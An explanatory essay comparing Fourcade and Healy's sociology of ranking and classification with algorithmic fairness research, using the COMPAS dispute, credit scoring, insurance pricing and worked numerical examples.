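# Fourcade and Healy's sociology of classification and the algorithmic fairness debate

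## What algorithmic fairness research measures and what Fourcade and Healy study

Research on algorithmic fairness, mostly in computer science and statistics, tests whether automated predictions and decisions treat groups of people unequally. It usually examines one model at a time, such as a program that predicts who will repay a loan or who will commit another crime. The sociologists Marion Fourcade, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kieran Healy, of Duke University, study something broader and much harder to measure. They ask what happens to a society when banks, insurers, employers and public agencies routinely rank people. Showing that a model passes a fairness test does not answer that question.

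People can state the fairness question precisely, and a 2016 dispute in the United States over a criminal risk score did much to settle how they state it.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived in jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 meant "low" risk, 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

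In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), who concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. They had obtained the county's scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. Anyone arrested for a new offence within two years counted as a reoffender, and any score above "low" counted as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the resulting counts:

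| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A false positive here is a person with a medium or high rating who did not reoffend. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 were false positives, a rate nearly twice that for white defendants. The opposite mistake, a low rating for someone who did reoffend, was far more common among white defendants.

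Critics replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) records the two main replies. Flores and colleagues checked whether a given score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants, and found that it did. Northpointe pointed out that people the tool flagged reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, which is close to the measure in the last row of the table. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who used the scores, but that it looked very different to a defendant the tool had wrongly flagged.

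*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the two-year dataset was constructed. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, so correcting it does not settle the dispute in either side's favor.

### Why both sides could be right

The critics' main criterion is calibration: people with the same score should have the same rate of the predicted outcome in every group. Write S for the score and Y = 1 for a person who reoffends. Then, for every score s,

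P(Y = 1 | S = s, Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, white).

ProPublica's comparison rests on error-rate parity, which requires a model to make each type of mistake equally often in every group. With a cut-off c, above which a person counts as high risk, it has two parts:

P(S > c | Y = 0, Black) = P(S > c | Y = 0, white)

P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, Black) = P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, white).

A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score go on to reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. Error-rate parity requires that, among people with the same outcome, each group is equally likely to have been misclassified. Both sound like equal treatment, but COMPAS came close to calibration while failing error-rate parity at cut-offs across the scale. Chouldechova showed that a better design could not have fixed this, because no imperfect score can meet both criteria when groups reoffend at different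 rates.

The reason is arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. For each of them it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will not reoffend. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders gives

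FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In ProPublica's data the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even if a designer made PPV and FNR identical across the groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Equal PPV is, strictly, a separate criterion called predictive parity. Calibration guarantees it when a score has only two levels, but a calibrated ten-point score may not satisfy it at a particular cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed most of the gap between the two criteria with a theorem about average scores. They treat each score as a probability, so calibration means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group who score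 0.3 reoffend. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, where p is the base rate and x and y are the average scores of people with and without the predicted outcome. This rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p), so if x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the division is undefined. Equal error rates at every cut-off would also make x and y equal across groups, so a calibrated model can have them only if the groups have equal base rates or the model never errs. Meeting all the fairness conditions approximately requires something close to one of those two cases. The result also applies to scores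 assigned by human judges.

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one criterion over another. Chouldechova went further and examined the consequences of a hypothetical rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and twelve extra months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Fairness researchers therefore did study how scores affect people, though for one decision at a time.

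All of this was in place by early 2017 and is now history, but the field kept the habit of looking first for a disparity between groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) later criticised this habit.

### Life chances and the ranking of people

An analyst can run all these tests without asking why defendants should be scored from 1 to 10 at all, or what happens when lenders, insurers and employers also use similar scores. Fourcade and Healy start with those questions and use tools from the sociology of class to study them.

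The oldest of those tools is the German sociologist Max Weber's idea of life chances, meaning a person's prospects of obtaining goods, income and standing. Weber placed people in the same class when they shared a specific cause of their life chances, and he looked for that cause in the market, in the property they owned and the skills or services they could sell. Later scholars of class mostly took this to mean jobs. But Weber had ended his passage on economic classes with a remark about creditors and debtors, and Fourcade and Healy's *Classification Situations* (2013, reprinted 2017) builds on that remark.

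Fourcade and Healy studied American consumer credit, where the company FICO claims that lenders use its scores in 90% of decisions. They argued that most research on inequality treats markets as places where existing differences of race, class and gender take effect. They proposed that lenders' scoring also creates new positions that affect people's life chances, and they called these positions classification situations. This moved part of the explanation of class from work to consumption, and from official categories, such as those of a census, to private ones that firms may keep as trade secrets.

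*Seeing Like a Market* (2017) extended the argument beyond credit. To explain where the data comes from, Fourcade and Healy described a data imperative, an institutional pressure on organisations to collect as much data as they can, whether or not they have a use for it. They called the advantage a person draws from the resulting records eigencapital. They also made the moral claim that people come to experience a good or bad score as something they have earned. They left open how far any of this had already happened, writing of "fragments, shreds and patches of a possible future".

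The title of their book, *The Ordinal Society* (2024), draws on a distinction between two ways of classifying. Nominal classification says what kind of thing something is. Blood types A and B, for example, are different, but neither ranks above the other. Ordinal classification places things higher or lower on a scale, as an airline does with silver, gold and platinum members. In *Ordinality and its Discontents*, Barnard and Fourcade add a third principle, the cardinal count, such as the number of miles a member has flown. They argue that contemporary societies increasingly favour ordinal classification, a shift they call ordinalization.

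The types do not stay separate in practice. In *Categories All the Way Down* (2017), Fourcade and Healy argue that institutions keep turning measures back into kinds. For example, when COMPAS gives a defendant a score of 8 out of 10, the court sees a "high-risk" person.

The book brings together the earlier work, with chapters on the data imperative and on classification situations, and extends it to citizenship, finance and people's sense of themselves. Fourcade and Healy now describe a whole society "governed through measurement". They claim that scoring stratifies people, and appears to justify the result, even when the data are bad or the analysis is spurious. This claim matters especially for the comparison with fairness research because, if it is true, the accuracy of a model is separate from the power of its rankings.

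Fourcade and Healy do discuss bias. In *The digitalizing process*, a review of the book, Chorev (2025) praises its summary of research on how algorithms reproduce inequalities of race, class, gender and sexuality, but thinks this material "may obscure more than it reveals". Chorev prefers the 2013 article, in which lenders let in people they had once shut out and then charged them different prices. The complaint is reasonable. Where the book dwells on old inequalities that persist, Fourcade and Healy study much the same thing as the fairness researchers, so the case for a distinct ordinal society has to rest on something else.

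### Farrell and Fourcade on writing fairness into code

Fourcade addressed the technical debate directly in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), which she wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell; Healy commented on a draft. Farrell and Fourcade describe "arcane technical debates" over how to translate fairness and democracy into code. Some participants, they write, worry about legal liability, while others want regulators to be able to verify that rules are followed, or hope to design a better politics. Social scientists often ask instead how algorithms govern in practice, how that compares with rule by bureaucracy or the market, and how it affects people's moral intuitions. Farrell and Fourcade worry both about unfair outcomes in particular systems and about society-wide consequences, which they admit are hard to study.

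Credit is again their best example. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged applicants by race or sex, or by stand-ins such as marital status, and refused to lend in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone who looked at a map could see this last practice, known as redlining. Once the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scoring individuals. Racial disparities persisted, but people received low scores one at a time, which Farrell and Fourcade argue made it harder for them to contest their treatment or act together. Machine learning made this harder still by using signals as faint as the average battery level of an applicant's phone.

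An auditor with the right data could find the disparity in such a system by comparing error rates between groups, but that comparison would not show that the people lenders turned down no longer shared a neighbourhood or a map. This point adds to the fairness question, though Farrell and Fourcade argue for it by illustration and do not measure how much protest the change prevented.

COMPAS is an awkward case for Farrell and Fourcade because few defendants could have explained their scores, yet the scores set off a very public argument about race. That argument depended on reporters who could fit statistical models and on a state's strong open-records laws, which would not cover a bank's scoring files. The case therefore supports Farrell and Fourcade's narrower point that people now usually need computing specialists to challenge a classification.

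## How scores sort people into market positions

COMPAS turns a questionnaire into a score, and the score into a label that a judge can act on. Fourcade and Healy argue that firms do much the same to their customers, and then use the customers' responses to score them again. Organisations collect records, convert them into scores, divide the scores into tiers, attach offers and prices to the tiers, and record how people respond.

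### From records to offers

Firms first collect data about people, often without a plan for using it. To explain this data imperative, Fourcade and Healy draw on the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many practices because others expect them to, whether or not the practices help with the work. Professionals recommend gathering data, other firms already do it, and technology makes it easy. Firms assume that the records will be worth something one day. They can also turn to data brokers, who merge records from many sources into lists and profiles.

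The account is plausible but hard to tell apart from ordinary self-interest, since an economist would also predict that firms hoard cheap data that might prove profitable. Firms that kept collecting data at a loss would be clear evidence for it. The closest case in the 2017 article is a public body, the US National Security Agency, which gathered so much data that its analysts may not have been able to make sense of it.

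Brokers can merge records only if they know which ones belong to the same person. In the United States, the Social Security number made matching them much easier. The government introduced it during the New Deal to track workers' earnings, tax officials adopted it in the early 1960s, and from 1970 the law required banks to collect it from their customers.

Analysts then reduce the merged records to scores, and someone has to decide where the lines between tiers fall. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and FICO divides them into five bands from "poor" to "exceptional". The sociologist Rogers Brubaker points out in *Comment and Reply* (2025), an exchange between Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, that those bands are only a guide for consumers and that each lender picks its own cut-offs. For mortgages that a person reviews by hand, the finance company Fannie Mae has six minimum scores between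 620 and 720, depending on factors such as the borrower's other debts and the number of units in the property.

Each tier comes with terms, such as a platinum card, a higher interest rate or a refusal. Because of these terms, a person's place in a tier is a classification situation. Like Weber, Fourcade and Healy define a class by a shared cause of life chances, but in their account firms create the classes by testing which groupings bring in the most money. Sociologists therefore cannot list the classes in advance and have to find out which groupings firms use.

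Brubaker doubts that these groupings are classes. If each lender sets a different cut-off, the people below one lender's cut-off have little in common except that lender's refusal. The sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman reply in the same exchange that some groupings outlast a single decision, and give "subprime borrower" as an example. Brubaker's objection still limits the concept, because a cut-off affects life chances broadly only if many organisations use similar ones or a person deals repeatedly with the same few organisations.

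Finally, the results of scoring become data for later scores. *Every Relevant Detail*, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's review of the book, describes how loops between what people do and what firms predict they will do narrow the choices people are offered next. A website that shows someone only expensive loans will collect data on which of those loans they prefer, but not on how they would have handled a cheap one. The loop can also involve several organisations. If an employer turns down an applicant because of a poor credit report, the applicant may fall behind on bills, which will make the next report worse.

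### Ranking and grouping in TrueSkill

The whole cycle is easier to see in a video game. Microsoft Research built TrueSkill to track players' skill and put them into competitive matches on the Xbox Live gaming service. Games from *Halo 3* to *Forza Motorsport 7* have used it. *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) treats ranking players and matching them as parts of one problem.

The system stores an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. After a match, it raises the winners' estimates and lowers the losers'. The changes are larger when the result is unexpected or the player's estimate is uncertain. The original version uses only the teams' final standings to make these updates. The matchmaker then searches for players with similar estimates. The same estimate therefore ranks players and determines whom they play, and the results of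 those matches change the estimate.

*TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes a version that also uses a player's kills, experience, squad membership, skill in other game modes and tendency to quit. Its designers chose these partly because shooting games already recorded them. The added data made the skill estimates significantly more accurate.

In a conversation with the podcaster Sean Carroll, Healy called rankings of this kind "super useful" to players, who get opponents of similar skill. Even a weak player should win about half the time in a well-matched game. A borrower in a low tier, by contrast, pays more for the same loan, which makes the next payment harder to meet. The harm in Fourcade and Healy's account must therefore come from the terms that organisations attach to the groups, since ranking people and grouping them by rank does not by itself make anyone worse off.

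### Eigencapital and market value

People carry some of their standing from one organisation to the next, and Fourcade and Healy call this eigencapital. They adapt the term from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's cultural capital, a familiarity with the tastes of the dominant class. People acquire cultural capital slowly, mostly from their families, and it works best when it looks effortless. Bourdieu insisted that nobody could easily measure it, whereas eigencapital consists of measurements. People can also have eigencapital without knowing it, since few know what their records contain. The two kinds of capital overlap because people who are already well off tend to have good scores.

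The name refers to eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a non-zero vector v that A stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line:

Av = λv,

where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Analysts use eigenvectors to boil many measurements down to a few. Suppose a firm has two measures of each customer, punctuality in paying bills and years at the same address. It rescales both to have a variance of 1, and finds a correlation of 0.6 between them. The correlation matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, and its leading eigenvector gives the two measures equal weight, with an eigenvalue of 1.6. The total variance is 2, so a single score that adds the measures together keeps 80% of the variation among customers. It discards the remaining 20%, which is what separates a punctual customer who moves often from a late payer who never moves.

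Fourcade and Healy have in mind this sort of reduction, along with linear models and measures of a person's centrality in a network. The name only loosely describes how firms compute scores, because a lender can add up points on a scorecard without calculating an eigenvector. It works better as an image of many records condensed into a few numbers that stand for a person.

A person's eigencapital can also differ from their market value. Companies may pay a great deal for lists of people with gambling problems, or with chronic diseases that require medication. The gambler gains no advantage from being on such a list, but occupies a position that is very profitable for the list's buyer.

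A lender can earn more from borrowers with worse scores. Suppose it loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and ignore its other costs. If it charges 8% to borrowers with a 5% risk of default, it earns 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 100, or $2.60 for every $100 it lends. If it charges 40% to borrowers with a 20% risk, it earns 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100, or $12, which is more than four times as much. A poor score may therefore bring a person more offers, though on bad terms, and someone who counted only refusals would miss this.

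### The economy of moral judgment

Fourcade and Healy expect many people to accept this sorting rather than resent it as they would a tax, because the scores appear to record only what a person has done. They call the result an economy of moral judgment. A payment missed through bad luck leaves the same mark in a customer's file as one missed through carelessness, and a customer whose parent quietly pays the bill appears in the file as a responsible adult. Healy told Carroll that people with good classifications feel virtuous, while those in poorer categories get the blame for their own situation.

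In their contribution to the 2025 exchange, Fourcade and Healy give an example from the 2008 financial crisis, when banks cut credit card limits. Credit scores depend partly on how much of the limit a customer is using, so a $2,000 balance that had been 20% of a $10,000 limit became 40% of a $5,000 one. Many people's scores fell even though their behavior hadn't changed.

Staying out of the records can also look bad. The sociologist Janet Vertesi tried to hide her pregnancy from data collectors by paying in cash wherever she could. When her husband went to buy $500 of Amazon gift cards with cash to pay for a stroller, the shop told him it had to report excessive transactions of that kind to the authorities.

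These cases show that records can make luck or caution look like misconduct. They do not show that people accept these judgments as deserved, a claim the 2017 article supports mostly by argument. Some evidence suggests that people are more selective about which scores they accept. Fourcade and Healy themselves cite the sociologist Barbara Kiviat, who found that both insurance regulators and the public distrusted the use of credit scores to price car insurance, even though the scores predict insurers' risk. Data on how someone drives seemed more acceptable. A narrower and more believable claim is that people may well accept a score as deserved when it measures conduct relevant to the decision, but object when it comes from another part of their lives.

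### Chorev's doubt about a single ranking

The book describes eigencapital as covering the "totality of one's interactions with the digital economy". In a review for a 2025 symposium on the book, Chorev took this to mean that firms are moving towards one overall ranking of everybody, and asked why they would want it. A credit card company and a university need to know different things about a person. Chorev saw little evidence of such a move outside China.

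In their symposium reply, Fourcade and Healy deny that they ever predicted a single score. They write that a credit score represents eigencapital about as poorly as a single diploma represents cultural capital. Even China has several social credit systems, and American lenders choose among competing scores. The 2017 article supports their denial, since they had already written there that eigencapital "does not boil down to a single measure". But Chorev had reason to read the book otherwise, because in it they joke about "one score that will bind them all".

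The reply keeps the concept of eigencapital but makes it harder to test. If no number measures a person's eigencapital, researchers have to find out whether a good score in one place benefits that person in another. Chorev had made the same point by drawing on Bourdieu, who studied how people convert one kind of capital into another, as when the newly rich send their children to elite schools. Fourcade and Healy seemed instead to be adding all the kinds together. They agree that conversion matters, and suggest that researchers could now study something like exchange rates, because the things people convert are already numbers. One possible case to study is a plan that eight leading American colleges announced in spring 2025 to consider applicants' records in online debates where other students score their civility. A researcher could check how much a better civility score improves the odds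 of admission.

Scoring is also more limited in some countries than in others. Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist who also wrote for the symposium, notes that Mexicans and Brazilians use Facebook more per head than Americans do, yet have no direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a service that helps people track their credit. Fourcade and Healy accept that commercial targeting is less pervasive in poorer countries.

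### Insurance and the survival of old categories

Although insurers price people by risk, insurance fits the theory less easily than one might expect. In her contribution to the symposium, Krippner writes that insurers still price largely by groups such as gender, age and marital status. They have found it difficult to combine those groups with scores for individual behaviour. *Gendered Market Devices* (Krippner 2024) describes insurance as the last bastion of overt, legal discrimination in the United States, long after the law banned gender classifications in employment, housing and credit. Healy told Carroll that data from cars could allow insurers to price each driver individually, which would undo the pooling of risk that makes insurance work.

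Fourcade and Healy answer that the law has let insurers keep the old categories, so they have had less reason to change, and that the industry is "catching up fast". Their more ambitious answer is that a set of categories with prices attached and a set of individual scores are "two sides of the same coin". They prove the point with a textbook dataset of car accidents in *The Duality of Categories and Attributes*, their part of the exchange with Brubaker, Krippner and Hirschman:

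| Group | Not injured | Injured | Odds of injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, urban, no seatbelt | 7,287 | 996 | 0.137 |
| Women, urban, seatbelt | 11,587 | 759 | 0.066 |
| Women, rural, no seatbelt | 3,246 | 973 | 0.300 |
| Women, rural, seatbelt | 6,134 | 757 | 0.123 |
| Men, urban, no seatbelt | 10,381 | 812 | 0.078 |
| Men, urban, seatbelt | 10,969 | 380 | 0.035 |
| Men, rural, no seatbelt | 6,123 | 1,084 | 0.177 |
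| Men, rural, seatbelt | 6,693 | 513 | 0.077 |

An insurer could treat the table as eight classes and charge everyone in a class the same. It could also turn the table into a scorecard, which would start with 0.137, the odds for an urban woman without a seatbelt, and multiply by about 0.58 for a man, 2.13 for a rural location and 0.44 for a seatbelt. This gives 0.074 for a rural man with a seatbelt, close to the 0.077 in the table, and extra terms for combinations of traits would make the match exact. Taking logarithms replaces the multiplication with adding points, as on a credit scorecard.

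The mathematics is right, but the two forms are less interchangeable when there are many attributes. Thirty yes-or-no questions define more than a billion classes, nearly all of them empty, so no insurer could learn their accident rates by counting. A scorecard can still produce a number for each class because it assumes the attributes combine in a regular way.

Krippner and Hirschman raise a different objection in *The Social Life of Scores*, their reply in the exchange. They accept the demonstration's logic but deny that it describes what insurers do. Insurers already had ways to price individual risk factors at the start of the twentieth century, but made little use of them because they clashed with professional norms, regulation and the idea of a shared pool. When insurers adopt machine learning today, they tend to put a driver in a demographic class first and then adjust the price a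 little for behaviour. Krippner and Hirschman are more convincing about present practice, because a series of studies has found that personalised insurance failed to arrive.

This weakens some parts of the theory more than others. A 20-year-old unmarried woman whose insurer prices her by age, sex and marital status is already in a classification situation, and it affects what she pays. But nobody thinks she deserves a higher premium for being 20. The economy of moral judgment depends on prices that seem to follow from conduct, and much of insurance is not yet priced that way. Fourcade and Healy come close to saying this when they write that the real novelty is the constant flow of behavioural data, whatever form an analyst gives it.

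The form may still matter for politics. Krippner and Hirschman argue that people in an insurance class can recognise one another, whereas two people with a credit score of 627 may have reached it in entirely different ways. The National Organization for Women sued Pennsylvania's car insurers on behalf of women who drove low mileages. It lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by gender. Fourcade and Healy warn against ruling out similar campaigns over scores, and Krippner and Hirschman now say only that scoring makes them less likely. Fourcade and Healy have since moved closer to that view, arguing in a 2026 reply to other reviewers, listed on Duke University's *Kieran Healy* page, that traditional collective action is difficult to mobilise against ordinal systems.

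## Why Fourcade and Healy think removing bias is not enough

Fourcade and Healy accept that scoring systems discriminate. Chorev picks out two sources of bias from the research they summarise in the book. Models learn from the records of an unequal society, and they also make errors when they rely on the wrong cues. In their 2013 article, Fourcade and Healy had already cited a Federal Reserve report to Congress on credit scoring, which found that minority borrowers were more likely than comparable white borrowers to get no credit or worse treatment. Fourcade and Healy's argument is consistent with fixing such problems.

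Fourcade and Healy also argue that scoring creates inequality as well as passing it on. In 2013 they wrote that credit scores "do not simply reproduce the status quo ante", because records of how people borrow predict outcomes far better than race or education does, and lenders act on those predictions. In 2017 they added that individual scoring avoids stereotypes but remains "a powerful agent of symbolic and material stratification".

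Neither article uses this to argue explicitly about unbiased models, but such an argument is easy to reconstruct. Organisations attach better and worse terms to different scores, and those terms affect people's life chances. Removing bias changes who gets which score but not the terms attached to it, so the gap between the best and worst positions remains. Brubaker puts this most bluntly, writing that even a perfectly impartial system "would not reduce the degree of inequality". The claim that the terms affect life chances needs the most evidence, and Fourcade and Healy take theirs mainly from American credit.

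### From refusing borrowers to pricing them

American banks once left lending decisions to officers who met applicants, judged their appearance and conversation, and listened to local gossip. Rona-Tas (2017), in *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, traces scoring to the Second World War, when banks lost many of these officers to the war effort and gave scorecards to unskilled staff. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded what is now FICO in 1956 and made the scorecard a statistical tool.

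Credit scoring became standard practice only after the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which barred lenders from using characteristics such as race, sex or marital status. A score based on an applicant's own borrowing complied with the law, and government institutions endorsed it as a neutral measure that would end racial discrimination. Fourcade and Healy therefore describe modern credit scoring as partly an unanticipated result of efforts against discrimination.

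Credit scoring also gave lenders a new way to treat risky applicants. The 2013 article distinguishes boundary classifications, which decide who can enter a market, from within-market classifications, which decide the terms people get once inside. A bank with only a rough idea of risk might refuse a doubtful applicant, but with a graded scale it could accept the same person and charge more. A 1978 Supreme Court ruling made this easier by preventing states from enforcing their interest-rate caps against national banks based elsewhere. The British trade magazine *The Banker* told lenders to stop pursuing accountants and lawyers, who earned them "peanuts", and to find "the customers who used to be turned away".

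Access to banking widened between 1989 and 2007. The share of American households with a transaction account, such as a checking account, rose from 85% to 92%, and in the poorest fifth it rose from 56% to 75%. But more people in nearly every social group also reported difficulty getting ordinary credit, and expensive lenders expanded. Payday lenders, which advance small sums against a borrower's next wages, grew from about 2,000 storefronts in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007, nearly as many as McDonald's and Starbucks combined. Their loans typically cost more than 400% a year. Payday lenders also depended on the spread of banking, since their borrowers need a bank account.

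These figures are better evidence that the two trends occurred than that scoring caused them. Deregulation happened over the same period, and one payday customer quoted in the article defended the lenders' prices by saying "They're not doing credit checks." The gap in interest rates between people with high and low scores is more direct evidence. It grew enormously from the late 1980s for mortgages, car loans and consumer loans. But Fourcade and Healy take this from a magazine report, and it cannot show what the same borrowers would have paid without scores.

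How much a score matters also depends on what people need to borrow for. In a 2009 survey of Americans who had bank accounts but also used payday and similar lenders, 38% relied on those lenders for basic expenses. American-style scores are much less common in countries with more developed welfare states.

### Credit records outside lending

A bad credit record does more damage when landlords, car insurers and employers consult it too. Rona-Tas calls such uses "off-label", the medical term for prescribing a drug for a purpose regulators have not approved.

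One danger is that errors spread. If a credit file wrongly lists a default, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake about that person. A large bank can absorb such errors because the customers it overcharges offset those it undercharges, but an overcharged customer has nothing to offset the loss.

The other danger is feedback. In a simplified version of Rona-Tas's equations, let R be a person's rating and X the financial circumstances it measures, with t marking the period:

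R(t) = aX(t) + error

X(t) = bR(t − 1) + other factors.

A good rating brings cheaper credit, which improves a person's circumstances, so b is positive. Off-label use lets the old rating also affect the "other factors", such as the person's job and rent. If c is the size of that extra effect, the fraction of a ratings gap that remains after each period rises from ab to a(b + c). With the invented values a = 1 and b = c = 0.3, a 100-point gap shrinks after two periods to 9 points without off-label use and to 36 points with it.

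Rona-Tas points out that this feedback makes ratings more accurate, since people with bad ratings become worse borrowers. Suppose 14% of people in a low tier would default if they paid the ordinary price for credit, but 20% default because they are charged more. A score that gives them a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated. An auditor who checked only its predictions would approve it, even though it helped cause the defaults. *Credit Reporting’s Vicious Cycles*, a 2016 law review article, similarly argues that in insurance and renting, even generally accurate underwriting can deepen racial and economic inequities when it makes unstable households pay more.

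Hiring fits the theory less well than it first appears to. In *An inside view of credit checks in hiring*, Kiviat (2017) reports that about half of American employers check applicants' credit history at least sometimes. But they read credit reports, with no valid score to rely on. For *The art of deciding with data*, Kiviat interviewed 57 hiring professionals, who guessed at the events behind a debt and tested whether candidates could give a good account of themselves. This is closer to how loan officers used to judge borrowers than to an automated ranking, although a bad record can still keep someone from being hired. Lawmakers can also restrict credit checks. According to the Cato Institute, Washington State did so first, in 2007, and at least nine other states have followed.

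### A lender that treats two groups alike

The gap between tiers can remain even when a lender passes a fairness test. For example, a hypothetical lender sorts 1,000 borrowers from each of two groups, A and B, into a high tier and a low tier. In both groups, 20% of low-tier borrowers and 5% of high-tier borrowers default.

Suppose the lender recovers nothing from defaulters and has no other costs. If a fraction p of borrowers default and the rest pay interest at rate r, each dollar lent brings back (1 − p)(1 + r). The lender breaks even when this equals 1, so

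r = p/(1 − p).

The break-even rate is therefore 25% for the low tier and 5.26% for the high tier. The table gives group A and two possible versions of group B:

| | Group A | Group B, first case | Group B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the low tier | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Low tier: repay / default | 160 / 40 | 160 / 40 | 320 / 80 |
| High tier: repay / default | 760 / 40 | 760 / 40 | 570 / 30 |
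| Share of repayers in the low tier | 17.4% | 17.4% | 36.0% |
| Share of defaulters in the high tier | 50.0% | 50.0% | 27.3% |

In the first case, the scores satisfy both calibration and error-rate parity, but 160 people in each group pay the higher interest rate even though they repay their loans. On a $1,000 loan, each of them pays $250 in interest, while a high-tier borrower pays about $53. The interest from these 160 people totals $40,000, the same amount the 40 defaulters in their tier fail to repay.

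Nobody can identify in advance the 160 people in the low tier who will repay. A more accurate model would help some of them but make borrowing much more expensive for the rest. Suppose it moved 60 of them into the high tier. The low tier would then contain 100 people who repay and 40 who default, and its break-even interest rate would rise to 40%.

The second case is the kind that fairness researchers look for. Calibration still holds, but people in B who repay are about twice as likely as those in A to be put in the low tier. Lowering B's rate to A's would move about 165 of these borrowers into the cheaper tier, which matters a great deal to them. But the lender would still charge the two tiers different prices.

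### How group differences return without group labels

A lender can produce the second case without recording anyone's group. Suppose a fifth of the people in each group face an unexpected $1,000 bill in a given year, and those without that much in savings miss a loan payment. If 30% of A and 60% of B lack the savings, 6% of A and 12% of B will miss a payment. A score based only on payment history will then rate B lower on average, even though the data contain no group labels or mistakes.

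Fourcade and Healy note in a footnote to their 2013 article that neutral rules can affect groups differently because the recorded characteristics are unevenly spread across them. In the 2025 symposium on the book, Krippner writes that the old categories have "gone underground" in the data. Firms may also group people by what they are likely to do or buy, using categories the book calls "post-demographic". *Every Relevant Detail* explains that these categories overlap with race, sex and class without matching them.

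Computer scientists know this problem well. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) explains that deleting a group label does not work because other variables act as proxies for it. One method in the thesis measures how much each input contributed to each of a model's predictions, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. An auditor could probably detect the savings gap this way, but would still have to decide whether to correct for it, given that missed payments do predict default.

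### The case for pricing by risk

The case for risk pricing is stronger than Fourcade and Healy's tone suggests, and they concede part of it, citing "ample evidence" that scoring has widened access. In the first case of the example, 8% of each group defaults overall, so a lender that charged everyone the same would need a rate of 8.7%. Compared with that rate, two-tier pricing saves each of the 760 high-tier repayers about $34 on a $1,000 loan and costs each of the 160 low-tier repayers about $163, so the total gains and losses cancel out. It is far from obvious that the 760 should subsidise the 160, some of whom may be better off than they are.

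Being refused a loan may also be worse than paying a high rate. If the law capped interest at 10%, a lender that could tell the tiers apart would turn the low tier away, and the 160 would get no loan. American reformers worried about this between the world wars. Experts from the Russell Sage Foundation argued that slightly higher legal rates on small loans would attract mainstream lenders and drive out illegal ones, and most states had followed their advice by the late 1930s.

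Fourcade and Healy have not shown that charging the low tier 25% is wrong. Their argument is more convincing about the limits of comparing groups. If the lender raised the low-tier price to 40%, well above the cost of the risk, and default rates did not change, calibration and error rates would not change either. An auditor who compared only groups A and B would miss the increase. The defence of risk pricing also assumes that high prices do not themselves cause defaults, which Rona-Tas disputes.

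### What fair-ranking methods change

Some fairness researchers not only measure disparities but also change the rankings. In *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) give the example of eight university applicants, four of them women. An admissions officer ranks them by the sum of their school grades and two test scores, and interviews the top four, who have 14, 12, 11 and 10 points. Only the applicant with 11 is a woman. If women must get half the interviews, a woman with 8 points replaces the man with 10, and the interviewees' combined score falls from 47 to 45. Because the officer interviews people in order, a stricter rule also balances the sexes throughout the list, which puts the woman with 11 points above the man with 12.

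The woman with 8 points now has a chance of admission that she didn't have before. But there are still only four interviews, so four applicants don't get one.

Several methods in Ferrara's thesis repair the ranking at an earlier stage by correcting for the prejudices of the people who compare candidates, candidates' unequal chances of being compared, and bias from combining several rankings into one.

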